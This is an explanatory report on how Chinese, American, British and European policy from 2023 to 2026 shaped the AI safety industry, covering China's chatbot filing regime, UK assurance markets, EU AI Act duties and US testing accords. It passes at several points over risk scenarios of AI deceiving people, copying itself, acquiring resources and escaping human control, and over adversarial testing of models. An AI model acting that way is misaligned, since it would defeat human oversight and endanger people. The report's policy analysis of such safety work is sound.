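# The growth of the AI safety industry under Chinese, American, British and European policy

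## What the AI safety industry is and how governments came to support it

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm by accident, through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. The AI safety industry consists of the companies, public institutes, non-profit organisations and laboratory teams that do this work for pay. Since 2023, China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each made AI safety part of public policy, and in that time organisations that test, secure, certify and study AI systems have multiplied.

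Policy and the AI safety industry grew at the same time, but that does not settle whether policy caused the industry's growth, because developers also take precautions that no law requires. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and most such risk management was still voluntary when the report was written. Judging how much governments contributed requires knowing which work counts as AI safety and how governments can bring about more of it.

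### Safety, security, assurance and evaluation

The most obvious kind of AI safety work is building safeguards into a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting society from attacks that use AI. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is to find flaws, confirm that they are real and coordinate the distribution of patches, working with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer to join.

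AI assurance is the British government's term for services that measure, test, audit or certify whether an AI system is trustworthy. One example in the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is the Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service of the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. BSI examines a customer's algorithms, models and datasets and independently checks whether the system works as intended. It follows published technical standards, including one for measuring bias, so that its results are consistent and another auditor could repeat them.

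An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the underlying capability.

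These categories overlap, so adding them up counts some work twice. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network is both an evaluation and security work. If an outside firm runs the test for a fee and vouches for the result, it is also assurance.

### Narrow and broad counts

The AI safety industry can be defined narrowly as only work on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. A broad definition covers all testing, compliance work, content filtering and security for any kind of AI, including a bank's credit-scoring model or a shop's chatbot.

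BSI's auditing service clearly belongs in the broad count. It falls outside the narrow one because checking a customer's system for bias or poor performance does not show whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Most of BSI's business has nothing to do with AI, yet in a tally of companies it is one entry, the same as a start-up whose entire staff tests models.

The UK government's best-known estimates of its AI assurance market define it broadly, counting 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in to produce it). The government roadmap that gives these figures also cites an official analysis from November 2024 that estimated there were 161 UK-based assurance firms, and it acknowledges that third-party providers, which check other organisations' systems, make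 up a relatively small part of the market. A bigger market does not necessarily mean less harm. The government says the quality of what these firms sell is unclear, and it cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

What counts as AI safety has also changed during the period being measured. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in the 2025 edition of their report, but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from frontier AI. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, an American consortium for AI measurement still has one working group on bias and the limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security. A growth rate that spans these years means little unless it uses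 the same definition throughout.

The AI safety industry includes the safety teams of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain and the United States run state institutes that test advanced models, and standards bodies write the procedures that testers follow. Third-party evaluators such as Apollo Research examine other companies' models. Universities study the risks and the rules, as do research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and Concordia AI, which works from Beijing and Singapore. The industry also includes large consultancies such as Deloitte and small specialist firms such as Advai in Britain. Charitable donors pay for much of the non-profit work. Membership lists are a weak guide to who is active. The American consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments.

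### Three ways a government can enlarge the industry

The most direct way for governments to support the industry is to require safety work. China relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The EU's AI Act requires makers of certain systems to assess and document them. Such requirements do not automatically produce new companies, because a developer may be able to comply by adding to its own staff. Outside firms gain where the rules call for an independent tester, or where the work is too specialised to do in-house. Trump has avoided this approach, writing in the June 2026 order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

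A government can also fund AI safety work, either by employing testers itself or by giving money to others. The British roadmap includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable systems. That is about 1% of the value the government estimates the market already produces in a year, so the fund may help particular firms but cannot account for the size of the market. The latest British Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This larger sum is harder to interpret because only the testing of frontier AI clearly belongs in a narrow count of the industry.

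The third route, making safety work respectable, costs little, and its effects are the hardest to measure. A company that buys an audit usually cannot tell a good one from a bad one, so it relies on official endorsement. The UK government is therefore convening a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance workers, with professional certification or registration to follow. It expects this to bring customers to firms with certified staff and to persuade recruits that the field offers a career. It also considered a quality mark for auditing processes and formal accreditation of firms, but judged the market too immature for either. Donors probably respond to the same signals, since a grant to a charity is easier to justify to trustees when a government uses the charity's tests.

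Officials in the Trump administration had long distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". But on 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). By signing it he endorsed independent auditors (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), and he called the document "morally binding", although it has no legal force. By 3 December the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor before the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with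 signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The accord may not be the only reason for those contracts. According to Eastland, several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. For those companies, the accord may have changed little except the deadline.

### Policy from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Government | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China | Interim Measures on generative AI services take effect |
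| 30 October 2023 | United States | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| 1 August 2024 | European Union | The AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | United States | Trump repeals Biden's order |
| 14 February 2025 | United Kingdom | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
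| June 2025 | United States | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 2 June 2026 | United States | Trump orders a voluntary framework for testing frontier models |
| September 2026 | China | A state standards committee issues its third AI safety framework |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | Trump and six companies sign the safety accord |
| 30 November 2026 | United Kingdom | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for international agreement on human control of AI |

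All four governments could say that safety was a priority throughout much of this period, and they would have meant different things by it.

In China the first concern was political stability. Under the 2023 measures, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Much of the safety work that Chinese companies first had to do was therefore controlling chatbot output.

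According to NDTV's *Explained*, a September 2024 framework from Chinese regulators also included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The regulators sharpened this scenario a year later. The preface to National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI helps to build better AI, and raises the question of whether humans will be able to control its speed and direction. It also names promoting innovation as the first task. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports a state-led test that covers more ordinary faults, such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

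The European Union approached AI as a question of product safety and individual rights. The AI Act imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI, much as rules for machinery and medical devices do, and bans a few uses outright. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, with 10^25 computing operations in training as one marker of systemic risk. This is the broadest of the four approaches, and it supports a similarly broad industry of compliance work. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 large European companies asked for a pause or delay. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, an amendment meant to simplify the rules, which came into force in July 2026.

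Britain's concern was national security, which it made explicit when it renamed the institute in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. If they were right, the renaming changed the institute's public image more than its research. Burnham went further in a November 2026 speech. He wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly,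 and independent experts check how companies manage risk.

American policy reversed, then partly returned to its earlier course. Biden's executive order made safety and security the first of its eight principles and called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". It also required disclosures about models trained with more than 10^26 operations until it was repealed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then removed "safety" from the institute's name and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. Testing for national security continued under the new administration, while federal work on bias and civil rights shrank.

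Goswami and colleagues conclude that every major power put innovation ahead of accountability in 2025, though they base this on scoring they admit is subjective. The year is therefore a useful test of whether government backing sustained the industry. If it did, growth should have faltered then, especially in the United States.

Washington became involved again largely because of the models themselves. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks, threw the administration's hands-off strategy into disarray. The June 2026 order gave security agencies the lead in deciding which models need scrutiny, and it invited developers to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing such models to other trusted partners. CAISI, the civilian testing body, gained little, and officials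 told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it.

After Trump instructed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. The tasks that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its allocation is about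 $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget by the figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

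## China: safety services created by mandatory filing

China is the clearest case of a government creating demand for AI safety services. The 2023 Interim Measures require companies to submit a security assessment and filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. Small companies may struggle to do this alone, and vendors on Taobao, the country's largest shopping site, offer to do it for a fee.

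### Filing a chatbot, step by step

For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, published in March 2026, Nick Corvino asked vendors what it would cost to file a fictional start-up's product. He told them he belonged to a group of Peking University students who had fine-tuned Qwen, Alibaba's model. The same example can show what the rules require.

Companies first have to find out whether they must file. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an early draft of the Interim Measures required every provider of generative AI to the public to apply for a security assessment, but Article 17 of the final text requires this only for services that could sway or mobilise the public. The provider of a general chatbot open to anyone probably has to file, but a firm whose tool is used only by its own staff does not, because the Measures cover only services to the public.

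Choosing Qwen makes the next step easier. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) wrote for the filing process, allows a service to run on another company's foundation model only if the regulator already has that model on file. The students still have to check their own training data. They sample each source and discard it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items from the whole dataset, and at least 96% of those items must be clean. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

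The students also have to guard against 31 risks listed in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and a minimum number of blocked words for 17 of them. Multiplying those minimums by the number of risks in each group gives the following totals.

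| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum blocked words | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | none | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | none | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | none | 40 |
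| All groups | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 |

The complete list of blocked words must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the students decide how to distribute about three-quarters of them. They must update the list every week. The standard requires the list to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, although ChinaTalk reports that it must cover all 31.

The bank of test questions must cover all 31 listed risks, contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. The students draw at least 1,000 questions and have people grade the chatbot's answers, then repeat the exercise with software. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. ChinaTalk, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a range of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Both figures can be right because 2,000 is a minimum, but the gap suggests that companies prepare for much more than the standard requires.

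Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test whether the chatbot refuses the right questions. In samples of at least 300 questions, it must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that refuses every question about politics will fail. It must give acceptable answers to these questions.

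The students then write an assessment report or pay an outside agency to do the assessment. TC260's rulebook calls for a separate finding, with evidence, on every provision, and ChinaTalk puts the usual length of a report at more than 100 pages. If the students do the work themselves, three responsible people must sign the report, although one founder may sign in two capacities. The report may include provisions that the chatbot fails, as long as it explains why and describes a plan for meeting them.

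Review typically takes two to five months. If the regulator refuses, the students may have to start again, and the whole wait could be about a year.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while officials worked out the rules. He said the first approvals were essentially licences, but the process has since become more like registration.

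### What the online vendors offer

Corvino searched Taobao for "AI evaluation testing" and messaged several sellers. At first, they asked technical questions he could not answer and cut off contact. He then worked out a more coherent story with help from Anthropic's Claude and moved the conversations to the messaging app WeChat, where sellers talked more openly about CAC filing.

The vendors quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI service and noticeably less for a recommendation algorithm. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days while the students improved the model, and to refund the full fee if the CAC turned them down. Others offered to revise the documents until they passed. When Corvino asked whether the students could manage without help, vendors usually replied that the students could try but it would take time. One vendor said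 some industries need more than 500 pages of documents.

A refund clause like this gives the vendor a strong incentive to get the filing approved, but no particular incentive to make sure the chatbot is safe. The division of labour has the same effect, because the vendor handles the paperwork and leaves the customer to make any changes to the model.

Local governments may reimburse companies for the cost of filing. Cities and districts across China make filing a condition for one-off rewards, research reimbursements, computing subsidies or vouchers for using models. ChinaTalk found advertised awards of hundreds of thousands of yuan, and in some cases millions, so one award could more than cover the highest quoted fee. But companies can't count on the money, because many programmes accept only first-time registrants, cap their annual payouts or require local incorporation, and some make applicants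 compete. To the extent that companies file in order to qualify, industrial policy is creating part of the demand for safety paperwork.

All of this comes from a handful of conversations. Corvino does not give the number of vendors, and he bought nothing, so he could not check whether their documents lead to successful filings. The prices seemed negotiable, and the vendors had an incentive to make the procedure sound difficult.

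The price quotes allow a rough upper limit on sales of filing services. By March 2026 the CAC had published more than 6,000 filings. If companies had paid a vendor ¥80,000 for each one, total sales since the regime began would be ¥480 million, or about $66 million. The real figure is probably far lower, because Alibaba, with 67 filings, and other large companies can do the work themselves. Even the upper limit is only about 0.5% of the ¥89 billion that BotSmart, a Chinese safety supplier, gives for the country's AI safety market in 2024 alone.

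### The larger suppliers

Several companies offer more than help with paperwork. RealAI helps with filing and also sells adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), content filters and monitoring after launch. It often publishes safety research, and its work includes interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and scenarios in which AI escapes human control. BotSmart combines filing help with tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade other models' output. The internet and games company NetEase, the search engine company Baidu and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have built similar services. Such services often extend older cybersecurity products.

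Some of this business concerns severe risks. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has said that it uses NetEase to assess models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them. The 31 risks do not specifically include help with weapons or cyberattacks, so Zhipu appears to be paying for something that filing does not require. It is not known how common such contracts are, and RealAI would not tell Corvino how many customers it has. The suppliers also sell unrelated products, such as a BotSmart pen that translates text and digitises handwriting, so their total revenue would overstate spending on safety.

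RealAI, NetEase and Baidu were among the roughly 40 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Companies that sell compliance services benefit from detailed rules, but the drafters also included Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to pay to comply with them.

State bodies also offer testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, but in February 2026 it expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of new risks and publish the results.

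### Why independent safety work is scarce

Companies pay for safety work that helps them meet filing requirements. Researchers who want to study dangers that regulators haven't asked about need other funding, and China has few sources of it. In October 2026, ChinaTalk identified this shortage as the main bottleneck, ahead of any lack of concern about AI. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China with a combined $2.2 trillion, but none has become a major funder of AI safety.

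Part of the explanation is legal. The Charity Law of 2016 clarified charities' status, tax incentives and fundraising rules, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 now puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. This system suits a group that builds schools far better than one that wants to press the government on a neglected risk.

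A second law of 2016, on overseas non-governmental organisations, restricts foreign funding. To fund a safety group in Beijing, for example, a foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. The public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that in the years after the law, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their funds abroad to raising 80–90% at home.

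The laws are unlikely to be the only cause. Corruption scandals had damaged trust in Chinese charities before 2016. Companies also supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, while individuals gave 67% of donations in the United States. A company that depends on official goodwill has reason to stay with causes the state already favours. Health and education together received 62% of Chinese donations, and scientific research received about 10% of the roughly $21 billion total. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that it is unknown how much of this research money reaches independent safety researchers.

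The state fills some of the gap through institutions that also do other work. CAICT advises the industry ministry on many subjects besides AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and produces about one in ten of the Chinese papers in Concordia AI's database of frontier safety research, but it also develops the InternLM family of models. Safety teams at these institutions compete for staff and computing power with colleagues who are trying to make AI more capable. ChinaTalk also objects that state institutions are hierarchical and leave little room for a young researcher with an unpopular idea.

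The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit but did not add much capacity. Its Chinese name translates literally as "network", which describes it better than "association". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight member institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories, Peking University and Tsinghua University, the main contact point.

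Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. They think that setting it up as a network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. The association does not test models itself, although several members do. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. A tally of safety organisations that includes both CnAISDA and its members would count the same people twice.

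It has given prominent scientists and former officials a shared platform, and in July 2025 it reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Seventeen companies had signed the original version in December 2024, including DeepSeek, which did not sign the reissued one.

Groups outside the government can still grow. Concordia AI announced in spring 2026 that seven people would join it, some to work on safety testing.

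### Developments in 2026

On 20 March TC260 set up WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published days later were more commercial: AI agents, guardrails, human-like chatbots, personal data and methods for grading the security of applications. Safety vendors have an interest in what the group writes because a new standard can add to their customers' compliance requirements.

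Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July and called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems. He also supported open-source AI, according to a summary by Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China for the Sinica Podcast. Schaefer thought tighter controls on the release of open models were still possible. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* adds that Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", is a political slogan that dates from 2017 and covers more than publishing models. A start-up that builds on a free model the regulator has already reviewed has less to prove when it files. If China retreated from open models, filing would probably become harder and the help that safety vendors sell would become more valuable.

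Concordia AI released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* on 14 July. Its count of Chinese frontier safety papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Research, most of it in universities, was therefore growing despite the weak charitable sector.

In October ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed, moved to create a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes the department's purpose as keeping models in line with human intentions and safety constraints. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed was seeking ten researchers for posts mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

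The claim that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department comes from The Paper, a state-backed newspaper. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) traces the news to an internal email that The Paper obtained, so the various reports share one source. Ten posts is few for a company of ByteDance's size, but the promised computing resources could matter more if Seed provides them. The filing rules do not require such a department. ByteDance may be responding to the growing capability of its agents, to official interest in loss of control, or to both.

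### What the filing market buys

Corvino argues that China's safety industry has a more concrete market than the West's, because a Chinese company must satisfy the regulator before launch, while many Western vendors depend on customers who choose to buy. His evidence that the market exists is good. Nobody would pay for a filing dossier if filing weren't required, so policy created this demand. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, likewise treats the security assessment as a key step in launching a product.

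Steady demand can still be small and cheap to satisfy. The vendors' prices are low, approval has become more like registration, and base models that have already been reviewed reduce the work for each new applicant. Officials have also lightened rules before issuing them. They narrowed the assessment duty in 2023. Their 2026 regulation on AI companions banned virtual partners for minors but dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

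The other common view is that most of this spending buys political censorship. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined sample test questions that one of the organisations behind the standard had helped write. Some treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as a danger to national unity. Its researcher Alex Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered no programmes and praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic traditions. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some but added official talking points. This small test shows that the political requirements affect the product, but it cannot measure what companies spend.

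The standard only partly supports this view. Violations of core socialist values account for 64% of the minimum blocked words but 35% of the minimum test questions. That group also includes pornography and the promotion of terrorism, which many governments restrict. The standard requires more questions on discrimination than on any other group. Better evidence comes from Sheehan, who said that the "overwhelming majority" of the hours companies spend on compliance go to political content and social issues. This is one expert's judgement and is not backed by published accounts, but no source offers a competing estimate.

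The two views are compatible because China has a dependable market for controlling what chatbots tell the public, and a much weaker one for preventing severe harm. TC260's 2024 rulebook tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for those dangers. AI Safety in China found that the final national standards of 2025 kept the focus on current harms. Corvino adds that leading Chinese developers have performed poorly on tests of dangerous capabilities, with little response from regulators.

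AI agents could extend the compulsory part of the market to severe risks. A list of blocked words is little use against software that makes payments or breaks into other systems. In May 2026 three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, The Standard reports. A mandatory national standard for agent safety is also being prepared. Corvino expects regulators to leave the technical problem to companies and punish them after an agent causes trouble. Developers would then need testers who can find out what an agent will do, which is harder than writing a filing report in 15 working days.

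## The European Union and the United States: legal duties and voluntary promises as sources of demand

Like China's filing rules, the EU's AI Act requires a company to complete safety work before it may sell certain products. But the Act leaves most companies to check that work themselves, so it creates more business for lawyers, consultants and software firms than for auditors. The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Demand there comes from state laws, pressure from the White House and a promise that six companies made to the president.

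### A high-risk system, from duty to purchase

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has to meet the duties below before it sells the product in the EU. The last column lists what it might buy to help meet them, although the law doesn't require any of these purchases.

| Duty | Work for the recruitment company | Possible purchase |
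|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether the product is high-risk | Legal advice |
| Risk management | Identify likely harms, reduce them and test again | Consultancy |
| Data governance | Look for errors, gaps and bias in the training data | Bias-testing software |
| Record-keeping | Make the system log its activity and write technical documentation | Logging and documentation software |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand and overrule the ranking | Usually none, since engineers build this in |
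| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Measure error rates and resistance to attack | Security testing |
| Quality management | Write procedures and assign responsibility for them | Consultancy or certification |
| Conformity assessment | Compare the finished system with the Act's requirements | None needed |

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. After launch, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

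The Act lets companies assess their own compliance, without outside approval, in seven of the eight areas on its list of high-risk uses, including education, credit scoring and border control. The exception is biometrics, such as software that recognises faces. A provider of biometric systems needs an assessment by a notified body (an inspection organisation designated by a national government) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for meeting the Act.

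Outside inspectors also check AI inside medical devices, lifts and other regulated products wherever existing product law requires an outside inspection. The inspector is often the firm that already checked the product, so the Act may give existing companies more work without increasing the number of companies counted in the industry.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders. Goswami and colleagues point out that the EU can consider a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools, as well as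 the amount of computing used to train it, when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

Third-party evaluators sell this kind of testing, but developers may do it in-house. The Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further but is voluntary, so even in the EU, demand for independent testing of frontier models depends largely on developers' promises. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter commit to using qualified external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

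### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A business that used the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. The Commission assumed that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

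In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller gave far higher figures of €31 billion across the economy over five years and up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk system. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. His figure for a small business is close to the most expensive case in the Commission's supporting study, in which a company spends €330,000 to build a quality management system from nothing and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on that study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only companies that do none of the required work already face such high costs.

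Their reply is convincing for a bank or a maker of medical devices, which has had quality procedures for years, but less so for a start-up with ten employees. Later evidence also casts doubt on the Commission's assumption about the number of high-risk systems. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems and found 18% to be high-risk and another 40% unclear, and unclear cases create work for lawyers. None of these estimates measures the sales of safety vendors, though, because a company's own employees do much of the work.

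### The Digital Omnibus

The recruitment company's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products were to follow a year later. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the recruitment company's duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

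Late standards were one cause of the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish their work by April 2025. They missed that date, so companies had no agreed way to show that they complied. The Omnibus gives the standards committees more time. Their finished work could reduce demand for auditors in biometrics, because a biometrics company that fully applies harmonised standards will be able to assess itself.

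The effect on suppliers is harder to establish. A customer that had planned to buy documentation software for August 2026 could delay the purchase, and a consultancy that had hired for the deadline may have had too little work for its new staff. Both are reasonable guesses, but confirming them would take sales figures from before and after July. Suppliers whose products also help with privacy law or cybersecurity probably lost less, since the deadlines for those duties did not change.

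Strict rules can also reduce compliance work by keeping products off the market, since a product that never launches in the EU needs no conformity assessment there. Goswami and colleagues report that Apple and Meta restricted the launch of some AI features in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

### How European rules reach Indian start-ups

The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and it also affects suppliers through their customers. A European bank that buys software from a firm in Bengaluru may ask for evidence that its AI is safe. The Indian firm has a reason to pay for testing or certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, even though India has no AI law.

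India has 173 AI compliance and governance companies, which have raised $45.1 million in 11 funding rounds, according to Tracxn data reported by Financial Express. Each round funds one company, so at least 162 of the companies have no recorded investment. Mitigata, which sells cybersecurity and risk services, has more than 200 AI compliance clients, including banks, healthcare companies and technology firms.

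Brijesh Damodaran of the investment firm Auxano Capital told Financial Express that foreign clients, especially in the EU, demand AI assurance from Indian vendors, so compliance spending is becoming mandatory. Investors in this field have an interest in saying so. Indian law also contributes to this spending, because companies must comply with new data protection rules by May 2027. Mitigata's client figure does not separate the two causes.

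Most of what these companies sell counts as AI safety only in the broad sense. Their products find AI tools that employees use without permission, track where sensitive data goes and monitor for security incidents. Repello AI's work is closer to that of a frontier evaluator, because it attacks generative models to find their weaknesses.

### How Washington controls releases without a statute

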